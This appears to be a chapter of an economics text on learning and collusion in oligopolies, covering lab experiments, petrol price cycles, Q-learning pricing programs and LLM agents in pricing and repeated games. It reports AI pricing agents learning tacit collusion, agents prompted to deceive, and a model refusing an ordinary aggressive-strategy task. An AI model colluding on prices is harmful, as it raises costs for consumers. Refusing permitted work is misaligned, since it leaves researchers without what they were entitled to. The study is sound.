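Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested these predictions on 120 students in Berlin by varying what the students could see. Each market had four firms, each run by one student. The price was 100 minus total output, and the unit cost was 1. The students played for 40 periods, and in each period a student had a 2/3 chance of being allowed to change output. Total output would be 49.5 if the firms maximized their joint profit, 79.2 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 in the competitive outcome.

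| What students knew about the market | What they saw of their rivals | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Total output | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only that it was stable, all firms were alike and more output meant a lower price | Each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Nothing | Each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |
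| Nothing | Nothing | 93.6 |

The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence for imitation, because students had the same information about the market in both. Seeing individual rivals' profits raised output by about nine units. Publishing each firm's figures could therefore make a market more competitive, although regulators often worry that it helps firms collude.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Students in the fourth row lost money in almost every period, which imitation should have corrected. Huck and colleagues suspected that some of them didn't understand the situation. Students in the last row could not imitate anyone, yet their output was close to competitive, far from the collusion that trial and error predicts. Their output was still falling, so 40 periods may have been too few to reach it.

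Few students followed one rule exactly. With full market information, two thirds moved at least partly towards the best reply, but hardly any moved all the way. Many also moved towards their rivals' average output, whatever those rivals had earned. The first group had a calculator that could show the best reply, which may have brought them closer to the Nash equilibrium than real managers would get.

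Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, also varied the information, in markets with three firms. They considered a second kind of imitation, in which firms copy the "exemplary" firm, the one whose output would be best for the group if everyone adopted it. If one firm makes 19 in the earlier example while the others make 20, the firms making 20 earn the most, but the firm making 19 is the exemplary one, because each would earn 437 if all three made 19. Copying the exemplary firm leads to collusion. Offerman and colleagues designed one treatment for each kind of imitation and a third to encourage players to form beliefs about their rivals and respond to those beliefs, which leads to the Nash equilibrium. The results largely fitted these predictions.

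### What happens after the first 50 periods

Most of these experiments lasted 100 periods or fewer. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) ran one for 1,200 four-second periods. Each of the 72 students ran a firm in a market of two or three firms, and got new rivals after every 400 periods. They knew nothing about demand or costs except that these were the same for all firms and never changed. After each period, they saw the output and profit of every firm in their market.

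The price was 120 divided by total output, and the unit cost was 10. Firms also got a fixed payment of 10 per period, so profits were positive even in the competitive outcome. The first three rows below are predictions, and the others are medians from the experiment.

| | Output, two firms | Profit, two firms | Output, three firms | Profit, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum | 0.1 | 69 | 0.1 | 49 |
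| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 40 | 2.67 | 23.3 |
| Competitive outcome | 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 | 16.5 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 | 21.2 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 | 26.7 |

For the first 50 periods, the results looked much like those of earlier experiments. Output then fell below the Nash level, and by the last 400 periods, two-firm markets were almost fully collusive. Three-firm markets moved more slowly and varied much more, and their median output was below the Nash level only in the last 400 periods.

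In the first 50 periods, the students adjusted their output strongly towards the highest in their market. In the last 50, this tendency had almost disappeared, and they moved towards their rivals' average instead. They also showed signs of trial and error throughout.

Matching a rival's output helps sustain collusion, much as tit for tat does. When two firms each produce 0.1, one can raise its profit from 69 to 109 by increasing its output to about 1, which reduces its rival's profit to 20. But if the rival matches the increase in the next period, the gain lasts only four seconds when periods are short. Both firms then earn about 60, and the first does better to cut back.

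The students did this without learning the best reply. In a paid quiz afterwards, most knew that a firm could gain by breaking away from the collusive outcome, but very few knew that the Nash output was the best reply to itself. Collusion collapsed in the last few periods before the students changed partners, as it does in repeated prisoner's dilemmas when everyone knows which round is last.

The experiment had several features that favour collusion. Partners stayed together for 400 periods, could see any deviation immediately, and could retaliate as quickly as firms that use pricing algorithms can. Collusion also increased profits far more than it would in the three-firm example. The results show that 50 periods can be too few to reveal how a market will settle, but they don't show that firms in most markets will eventually collude.

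A firm gains more from breaking a cartel agreement when there are more firms in the market. With the demand and costs of the three-firm example, breaking the agreement raises a firm's profit by 12.5% if there are two firms, 33% if there are three and 56% if there are four. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* argues that incentives like these, and not just the difficulty of coordinating a larger group, can explain why firms collude more in experimental markets with fewer firms.

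### Do markets select profit maximisers?

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, although managers rarely know enough to do so. In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that this doesn't matter, because firms that don't act as if they maximise profit will go out of business.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made a more cautious argument. A firm survives by making a positive profit, and for that it has to do better than its actual competitors, but it doesn't have to do as well as possible. In his example, travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the travellers still on the move will be, even if none of them planned their route.

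Selection can also change an industry even when no firm adjusts. If wages rise, firms that happen to employ fewer workers for each machine will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will use less labour. We can predict the direction of the change from this, but the survivors may still be far from the best mix of workers and machines.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. In his example, a million pairs of people toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Similarly, with enough firms at the start, some would last a long time by luck alone.

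Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's argument can fail because of spite when firms have market power. If each firm in the earlier example also has fixed costs of 390, it earns 400 before those costs at the Nash equilibrium and 10 after them. If one firm raises its output to 21, its profit after fixed costs falls to 9, but each of its rivals makes a loss of 10. If losses force firms to close, the only survivor is the one that didn't maximise its profit. With fixed costs of 300, all three would survive, so spite is most dangerous when profits are small.

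Schaffer's objection is weak in a market with many small firms. With 1,000 firms instead of three, the Nash price would be 20.08, almost the same as the competitive price, and one firm's expansion would barely affect the others. But selection can be unreliable for other reasons. Prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, so a rule that was profitable at first may not stay profitable. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* models this process and finds that selection favours profit maximisers if firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, but may not if they can raise money from investors.

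### Routines and growth

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in a dissertation finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that simple models of an industry showed the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned. Winter and Richard Nelson later developed an alternative in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*.

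In their account, a firm mostly follows routines, or established ways of doing things such as setting prices, ordering stock and deciding how much to invest. Profitable firms grow, which spreads their routines, while unprofitable firms shrink or look for better routines. Routines therefore act like genes, except that a firm can change them deliberately.

Growth can produce the replicator equation even if no firm copies another. If every firm reinvests all its profit in new capacity, each firm's capacity grows at a rate proportional to its profit per unit of capacity, which is its payoff in the equation.

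Copying the firm with the highest total profit favours high output, but growth through reinvestment favours routines that reduce costs. In the Cournot example, a firm making 21 units earns more in total than a firm making 20, but both earn 19 per unit, so reinvestment wouldn't increase the larger firm's share. A firm that cut its cost per unit from 20 to 18 would earn more per unit and gain share.

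Imitation resembles reproduction only if firms can see what made another firm successful and copy it accurately. They can easily copy an output level, but a rival's way of running a factory may be hard to observe. Alchian pointed out that even an inaccurate copy can be useful, because it is sometimes better than the original.

Imitation has the effects that the replicator equation predicts only if the population is also large. Under Schlag's rule, a firm is more likely to copy another when the gap in their profits is larger. If a few firms in a large population expand beyond the Nash output under this rule, they earn less than average and their share of the population falls. But Friedman and colleagues point out that the same rule leads to the competitive outcome when all the firms are in one market.

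Even in a large population, the analogy depends on firms keeping the same revision rule. Many of the students who copied the top earner stopped after about 50 periods of low profits, whereas animals can't stop inheriting their behaviour when natural selection makes them all worse off.

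## Petrol stations and pricing algorithms

Firms in the Cournot model choose how much to produce, and the market determines the price. A petrol station instead posts a price and sells as much as drivers want to buy. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1883 that price competition can be much harsher. If two firms sell identical products at the same constant cost, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price falls to that cost.

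Bertrand's result requires every customer to go to the cheapest firm, which must also have the capacity to serve them all. The economist Francis Edgeworth objected that when capacity is limited, there may be no equilibrium in which each firm sets a definite price. The same problem arises if some customers don't compare prices. Suppose several sellers have no production costs and an average of 100 customers each, and each customer will buy one unit for up to 1.80. Two thirds of the customers see only one seller's price, and the rest see two prices and choose the lower. If all sellers charge the same, each sells 100 units. A seller who charges slightly less than everyone else sells 133, and one who charges more than everyone else sells 67.

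If everyone charges 1.80, a seller can raise its profit from 180 to nearly 240 by slightly undercutting the others. Undercutting remains more profitable than matching the others as the price falls, but a seller can always earn 120 by charging 1.80 to customers who see no other price. Once the others charge less than 0.90, undercutting would earn less than 120, so the seller does better to return to 1.80, and no single price can last.

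There is a mixed equilibrium in which each seller picks a price at random between 0.90 and 1.80. The probability of picking a price of p or less is 2 − 1.8/p, so half of all prices are below 1.20. Every price in the range earns 120 on average.

Edgeworth expected a cycle instead, in which firms undercut one another until one resets to a high price, the others follow, and the undercutting starts again. Prices vary in both accounts, but today's prices help predict tomorrow's only in a cycle.

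### Why undercutting can be an equilibrium

Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), showed that such a cycle can be an equilibrium if two firms take turns setting prices and each responds only to the other's current price. Their example, with the numbers rescaled, has no production costs and whole-number prices from 0 to 6. At a price of p, customers buy 6 − p units, all from the cheaper firm, which earns p(6 − p). If the prices are equal, the firms split this profit. A monopolist would charge 3 and earn 9.

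| Turn | Move | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 resets | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Firm 2 undercuts | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | Firm 1 undercuts | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | Firm 2 undercuts | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | Firm 1 undercuts | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Firm 2 undercuts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each firm undercuts because it expects the other to do so. In turn 3, for example, firm 1 could match firm 2's price of 4 and earn 4. Firm 2 would still cut to 3, and firm 1 would then cut to 2 and earn 8, for a total of 12. If firm 1 undercuts immediately, it earns 9 + 5 = 14, and its prospects afterwards are the same in both cases.

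At the bottom of the cycle, both firms want the price to rise, but each would rather the other raised it first. The firm that resets earns 14 over the rest of the cycle, and its rival earns 16. If the firms value future profits almost as much as present ones, a firm facing a price of 0 resets with probability 70% and otherwise waits. The firms randomise only at this point in the cycle. Together, they average 4.67 per turn, about half the monopoly profit.

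The same two firms have another equilibrium, in which both charge 3 forever and earn 4.5 each per turn. If one of them cuts to 2, it earns 8 that turn, but its rival then cuts to 1. The first firm earns nothing for the next two turns before the price returns to 3, so it gets 8 over three turns instead of 13.5. The payoffs alone therefore don't determine whether prices will cycle or stay constant.

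### Petrol prices in Toronto and Perth

Petrol prices in some cities closely resemble Edgeworth's cycle. In a 2002 dissertation, *Edgeworth price cycles in retail gasoline markets*, the economist Michael Noel found that Toronto stations raised their prices by an average of 5.6 cents per litre at each reset, or 170% of their average profit margin. Large firms reset first and the rest usually followed within 24 hours, after which small firms were the first to undercut.

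Cycles are far from universal. Noel found them in just over 40% of the data from 19 Canadian cities over 574 weeks. They were more common in cities with many small independent firms, while prices tended to stay fixed for long periods in cities with few of them. Zimmerman, Yun and Taylor examined 355 US cities from 2001 to 2007 and found cycles in relatively few, mostly in the upper Midwest.

Petrol prices also cycle in Perth, Australia, although stations there can't take turns changing them. By law, they must submit the next day's prices by 2 pm and keep them for 24 hours. *Gasoline Price Cycles Under Discrete Time Pricing* reports that firms there change prices almost every day, and concludes that this limits the relevance of Maskin and Tirole's model, in which a firm keeps its price while its rival responds.

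Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used 15 years of daily prices from every station in Perth to show how the cycle became more profitable. Before April 2009, prices could jump on any day, and the average cycle lasted from one to five weeks. By 2012, stations raised the price every Thursday, then cut it by two cents a day until the next Thursday. BP, the largest retailer, led the change.

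| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2009 | BP starts raising prices on Wednesdays, and its rivals follow on Thursdays |
| August 2009 | Caltex switches to Fridays and the other rivals follow, leaving BP 10–15% more expensive for two days a week |
| December 2009 | BP switches to Fridays too, and the cycle becomes unstable |
| March 2010 | BP raises prices on a Thursday once, and its main rivals settle on Thursdays the next week, with some BP stations again leading on Wednesdays |
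| About ten weeks later | BP skips its Wednesday rise; Caltex still moves on Thursday, but the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths wait until Friday |
| 2011–2012 | BP skips its Wednesday rise several more times, and Coles and Woolworths now move on Thursday without it |
| August 2012 | BP stops leading, and all the main firms raise prices on Thursdays |

Byrne and de Roos interpret the skipped Wednesdays as tests of whether rivals would coordinate without a leader. This interpretation is plausible, though it is inferred from prices. Each time, BP soon returned to its usual pattern, and changes in wholesale costs did not predict the skips.

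The two-cent rule limited undercutting and meant that a higher price on Thursday raised prices for the rest of the week. Average margins rose from 4.85 cents per litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also growing elsewhere in Australia, so Byrne and de Roos attribute only 1.00 to 3.49 cents of the rise, depending on the sample, to a change specific to Perth. That change increased margins by 19% to 64%. The rule lasted for years, even though estimates from elsewhere suggest that a station would sell about 20% more petrol if it cut its price by 1%.

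The price-transparency law may have helped the firms coordinate, because it let them see every rival's price and stopped them from responding until the next day. UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* contrasts Perth with Melbourne, where retailers could change prices at any hour and fought over timing for most of five years. In a 2026 seminar, *Negotiating Coordination*, Byrne described petrol retailers that spent three years making offers and counteroffers through their prices, including several kinds of price war, before they settled on a structure that increased every firm's profits.

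### Cycles around a mixed equilibrium

Real petrol prices are hard to compare with a mixed equilibrium because researchers don't know how many prices each driver sees. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2021) set that number themselves in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*. In their experiment, 233 people acted as sellers, nearly all in markets of six, and the customers were computerised. Each trading period lasted 90 or 150 seconds, and sellers could change their prices at any moment.

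In theory, the version of the market described at the start of this section has an unstable equilibrium if sellers gradually adjust towards more profitable prices. In the other version, some customers compare three prices, which gives the cheapest seller a bigger advantage over a seller in the middle. As in rock–paper–scissors, bigger rewards for winning should make the equilibrium stable.

| | Unstable version | Stable version |
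|---|---|---|
| Customers who see one, two or three prices | 67%, 33%, 0% | 80%, 10%, 10% |
| Predicted median price | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Observed, with full information | 1.32–1.34 | 1.47–1.50 |
| Observed, with limited information | 1.36–1.39 | 1.53–1.55 |

With full information, sellers could see their rivals' prices and their own potential earnings at every price. The stable version then matched the equilibrium closely, but only on average. Prices cycled in both versions. The median fell as sellers undercut one another and rose when some jumped to high prices. About 80% of the counted movements went in the predicted direction, compared with about 70% when sellers had less information.

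The cycles were larger in the unstable version, as predicted, but they did not fade in the stable one. Cason and colleagues compare the cycling to driving around a ring road, where the driver's average position is the city centre even though they never go there. Each trading period was short, so the cycles in the stable version might have faded with more time. Inexperience does not explain the cycles, because business professionals, many of whom had set prices at work, also produced them.

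### Programs that learn to charge more

Many firms now leave pricing to software. In a 2015 sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, over a third of sellers had automated their prices. Some programs follow rules that a person wrote, while others learn from experience. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies that supply repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning.

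Economists have mostly studied Q-learning programs, like those that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A pricing program of this kind keeps a table with an entry, Q, for each price it could charge in each state, where the state might be the prices that both firms charged last time. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price, with profit one period later worth δ times as much. After charging price a in state s, earning a profit of π and arriving in a new state s′, the program updates one entry:

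new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in s′)

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the old estimate is 6. The program earns 0.34, and the highest entry in the new state is 6.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 6.2) = 6.03. The program sometimes picks a price at random, because it would never test most of the other prices if it always chose the one with the highest entry.

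Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let these programs compete in a simulated market. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the two firms' products differed slightly, so a small price cut won only some of the rival's customers. If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs tried fewer random prices over time, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

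Two programs typically earned 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would make above the one-period equilibrium. This share fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four. Nobody had designed the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues took trained programs and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and later forgive it. This retaliation matters because undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price raises a firm's profit by about 22% for one period.

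### Collusion or a failure to learn?

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although their prices started to rise much earlier. A firm would need more than a thousand years to complete 500,000 periods at one price change a day, or nearly a year at one change a minute. Demand and rivals would also have to stay the same throughout.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) identifies another reason for the delay. While a rival is picking prices at random, it can't punish undercutting, so a program has no reason to keep its prices high. The programs can learn to collude only once they are experimenting less. With a more advanced algorithm, they reached collusion much faster, each playing a best response to the other, but only in some runs.

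Programs can also reach high prices without any threat of punishment. Suppose two programs with no memory of past prices both charge a low price and rarely experiment. Low profits gradually reduce each program's estimate of what that price earns. Once these estimates fall below an older one for a higher price, both programs may switch at about the same time and earn more. Each then raises its estimate for the higher price, although it would have lost customers by switching alone. Trial and error led Cournot firms to collude in a similar way when they all changed output at once.

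Researchers call this "spontaneous coupling". *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that it depends on the programs making similar errors, which last because the programs seldom test other prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes two ways to counter it. Programs collude much less if they take into account that a lower price attracts more customers. They can't become coupled if they update their estimates for every price in each period, not only for the price they charged.

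Coupling alone doesn't explain why the programs in the 2020 study retaliated and then returned to high prices, so at least part of what they learned seems to be collusion. But an observer who saw only steady high prices could not tell collusion from coupling.

### Petrol stations that adopted software

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that margins rose after stations adopted it, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. A 2020 working paper by the same team put the average increase at 9% for stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did.

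This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station understand its customers, since a single adopter should then benefit too. It fits the idea that each program was responding to the other. But the researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. A station might also adopt the software because its local market is changing. To deal with this, they used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption, which works only if those decisions affected local margins in no other way.

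The study also can't show whether the software learned, or what it learned if it did. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. Competing stations may therefore have used the same product, and the higher margins could have come from how its developer designed it.

### Language models as pricing agents

A language model needs no training in a particular market, so the main practical objection to Q-learning doesn't apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for only 300 periods in essentially the same market as the Q-learning programs. In each period, an agent saw its cost, up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits. It then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price.

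The researchers wrote two prompts and ran each 21 times. In both, they told the agent to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies. In the first, they added that it should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the one-period equilibrium with both prompts but substantially higher with the first, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Some agents charged more than a monopolist would.

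The wording of the prompts seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Agents with the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars and responded more strongly when their rival changed its price. The second prompt also contained an extra fact about demand, but this doesn't explain the difference, because agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more.

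Fish and colleagues tested whether this reasoning affected prices by rewinding the simulations and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that concern about a price war can raise prices, but it may not be the main reason they were high, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes mentioned one.

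The sensitivity to wording also makes it hard to predict what a real firm's agent would do, since its prompt would probably be longer and more specific. However, in an August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the main finding held up with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand and with different algorithms competing against each other.

Some firms, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between firms. Neither prompt in the experiment asked for one, so a ban on telling software to collude would have allowed both prompts. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and that a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands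 how its pricing technology works.

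## Populations of strategies written or played by language models

The pricing agents in the last section chose a new price every period. Researchers use language models in repeated games the same way, by describing the game, listing the moves so far and asking for the next one. Alternatively, they ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance, turn it into a computer program and let the program play, like the entries in Axelrod's tournaments.

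Asking a model for each move measures how it responds to a particular history and prompt. The model can react to anything that happens, but it may misread the history, and the researcher sees only its moves, not a rule. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, try to infer the rule by training classifiers on the play of four standard strategies, including tit for tat, and then applying the classifiers to the models' moves. Like the estimates for people, this method can identify only strategies chosen in advance.

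Asking a model to write its strategy as a program measures what it plans to do when someone gives it a goal. Anyone can read the program before using it, and a match of 1,000 rounds takes almost no computation. But the model can't revise the program mid-match if an opponent does something the plan doesn't cover. A model could therefore cooperate when it writes a program but not when it chooses each move itself, or the reverse.

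### Choosing each move

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which language models made almost 32,000 moves and wrote a short reason for each. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents: two copies each of ten standard programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every agent played every other agent, and then high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them.

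The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so we can compare the models' behaviour with the tipping points from earlier sections. The table covers three tournaments with the same two models.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Conditional cooperators needed to beat constant defection | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 20% | 77% | 87% |
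| 75% | None: defection always pays | 2% | 96% |

In the tournament with very short matches, Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase. The other eight survivors played suspicious tit for tat, which always defects against a constant defector. About three quarters of the moves were opening moves, so GPT-4o mini's 96% mainly reflects how it started matches.

In that tournament, Gemini's written reasons mentioned the length of the match for nearly all the sampled moves, while GPT-4o mini's mentioned it for only three in ten. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drove the decisions. That is plausible, but they observed only a correlation. Fish and colleagues had stronger evidence of this in their pricing agents, because they edited the agents' plans and saw the prices change.

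The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and dropped most of the standard programs. All three language models cooperated more than 90% of the time, but after cooperating with an opponent that defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%.

These response rates are more informative than the final populations, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. They also rounded each strategy's number of copies to a whole number. Under their formula, a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above the average to gain a copy, or 13% below it to lose one. In one tournament with a 25% chance of ending, the population never changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium, but rounding could produce the same result.

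### Writing a strategy in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. For each of these attitudes, each model wrote 25 strategies in plain language, and GPT-4o turned them into code. The researchers repeated this with three kinds of prompt. The default prompt described the game, the "refine" prompt also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the "prose" prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation without mentioning game theory. (Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers changed it to commercial engineering.)

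Each of the twelve agents in the simulated population has an attitude. For each 1,000-round match, an agent draws at random one of the 25 strategies that match its attitude. The agents play each other, and a Moran process, which favours agents with high payoffs, replaces one agent at a time until all twelve have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would win with a probability equal to its starting share.

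Each run started with four agents of each attitude. Over 100 runs for each combination of model and prompt, the aggressive attitude won between 4% and 19% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. But neutral strategies behaved much like cooperative ones, and both mostly resembled tit for tat, so about two thirds of the starting population were conditional cooperators.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 500 runs per condition. In balanced populations without noise, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. In the conditions with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude won.

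| Starting population | By chance | Range over the 12 combinations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, no noise | 33% | 2–27% | 24% |
| Balanced, noise | 33% | 14–40% | 40% |
| Two thirds aggressive, no noise | 67% | 12–65% | 65% |
| Two thirds aggressive, noise | 67% | 52–77% | 77% |

Chance alone would give 67%, which makes the 77% figure less alarming. Only two of the twelve combinations, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, were clearly above chance.

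The payoffs explain why the starting population matters so much for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt. These are its average payoffs per round without noise.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive earns | 1.29 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative earns | 0.99 | 2.57 | 2.09 |

In a balanced population, an aggressive agent meets three other aggressive agents, four cooperative agents and four neutral ones. It averages (3 × 1.29 + 4 × 1.80 + 4 × 1.55)/11 = 1.57, while a cooperative agent averages 1.82. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind, an aggressive agent does better, averaging 1.43 to a cooperative agent's 1.33. This is a stag hunt, with a tipping point between the two starting populations. The aggressive agents' advantage beyond that point is small, so luck still has a large effect, and they win about as often as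 they would by chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt had no such tipping point. Its cooperative strategies earned 1.89 against aggressive ones, while aggressive strategies earned 1.00 against each other. Cooperative agents therefore did better in any mix. Without noise, the aggressive attitude won only 12% of the time, even when two thirds of the population started with it.

Noise helps aggressive strategies mainly by hurting cooperative ones, which retaliate against accidental defections. In the 2025 study, two cooperative strategies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 2.99 per round against each other without noise and 2.07 with it. An aggressive strategy earned about the same against a cooperative one in both cases (1.42 and 1.45).

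However, a win for the aggressive attitude isn't always bad. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 refined its strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated far more. Starting from a two-thirds majority, they won 59% of the time instead of 12%, but they earned 2.43 per round against each other, not far below the 3 that full cooperation would bring.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does, but the evidence is weak. Google's two models differed significantly from each other with the default prompt. Each model also converted its own strategies into code, so differences in coding ability could have affected the results.

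### Programs that read each other

In the studies above, a program could learn about its opponent only by playing. If programs can read each other's code, as in the later Darwin Game, cooperation is possible even in a single round. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other player's program would defect against different code. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

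Language models can read strategic code fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code.

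They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, an agent could read the program its opponent had just used and rewrite its own, and the new programs could read each other while they played.

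Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. They also tried the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In this game, plain payoff maximisers took over regardless of the starting mix.

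Repetition, more than code reading, may have kept cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. After the first match, the programs inspected their opponents' code much less, and agents moved to simple rules similar to tit for tat. Cooperation between programs that can't read each other's code also depends mostly on repetition.

### Hundreds of users in larger groups

Tit for tat works because a player can punish the one opponent who defected. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups in which players cannot single out a defector, because they see only how many others cooperated in the last round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies, in the form of programs, for each of three games.

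In the public goods game, each player can contribute one unit per round, and the group splits double the total equally. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and each can take a normal share or twice as much.

The simulation has 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. They play 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user may then copy one other user's model and attitude by the Fermi rule, with occasional mutations. The table gives averages from the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

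| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users dominated and welfare was low in all three games. This seems to contradict the results for pairs, where aggressive strategies usually lost. The studies use different selection rules, but that can't explain why groups of 4 did so much better than groups of 64, since groups of both sizes used the same rule. The game also matters, because selfish users dominated the collective-risk game even in groups of 4.

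Group size has at least three effects, the simplest of which is on incentives. In a group of 4, a player who contributes 1 unit to the public good gets back 2/4 = 0.50, a net loss of 0.50. In a group of 64, the player gets back only 2/64 = 0.03, a net loss of 0.97.

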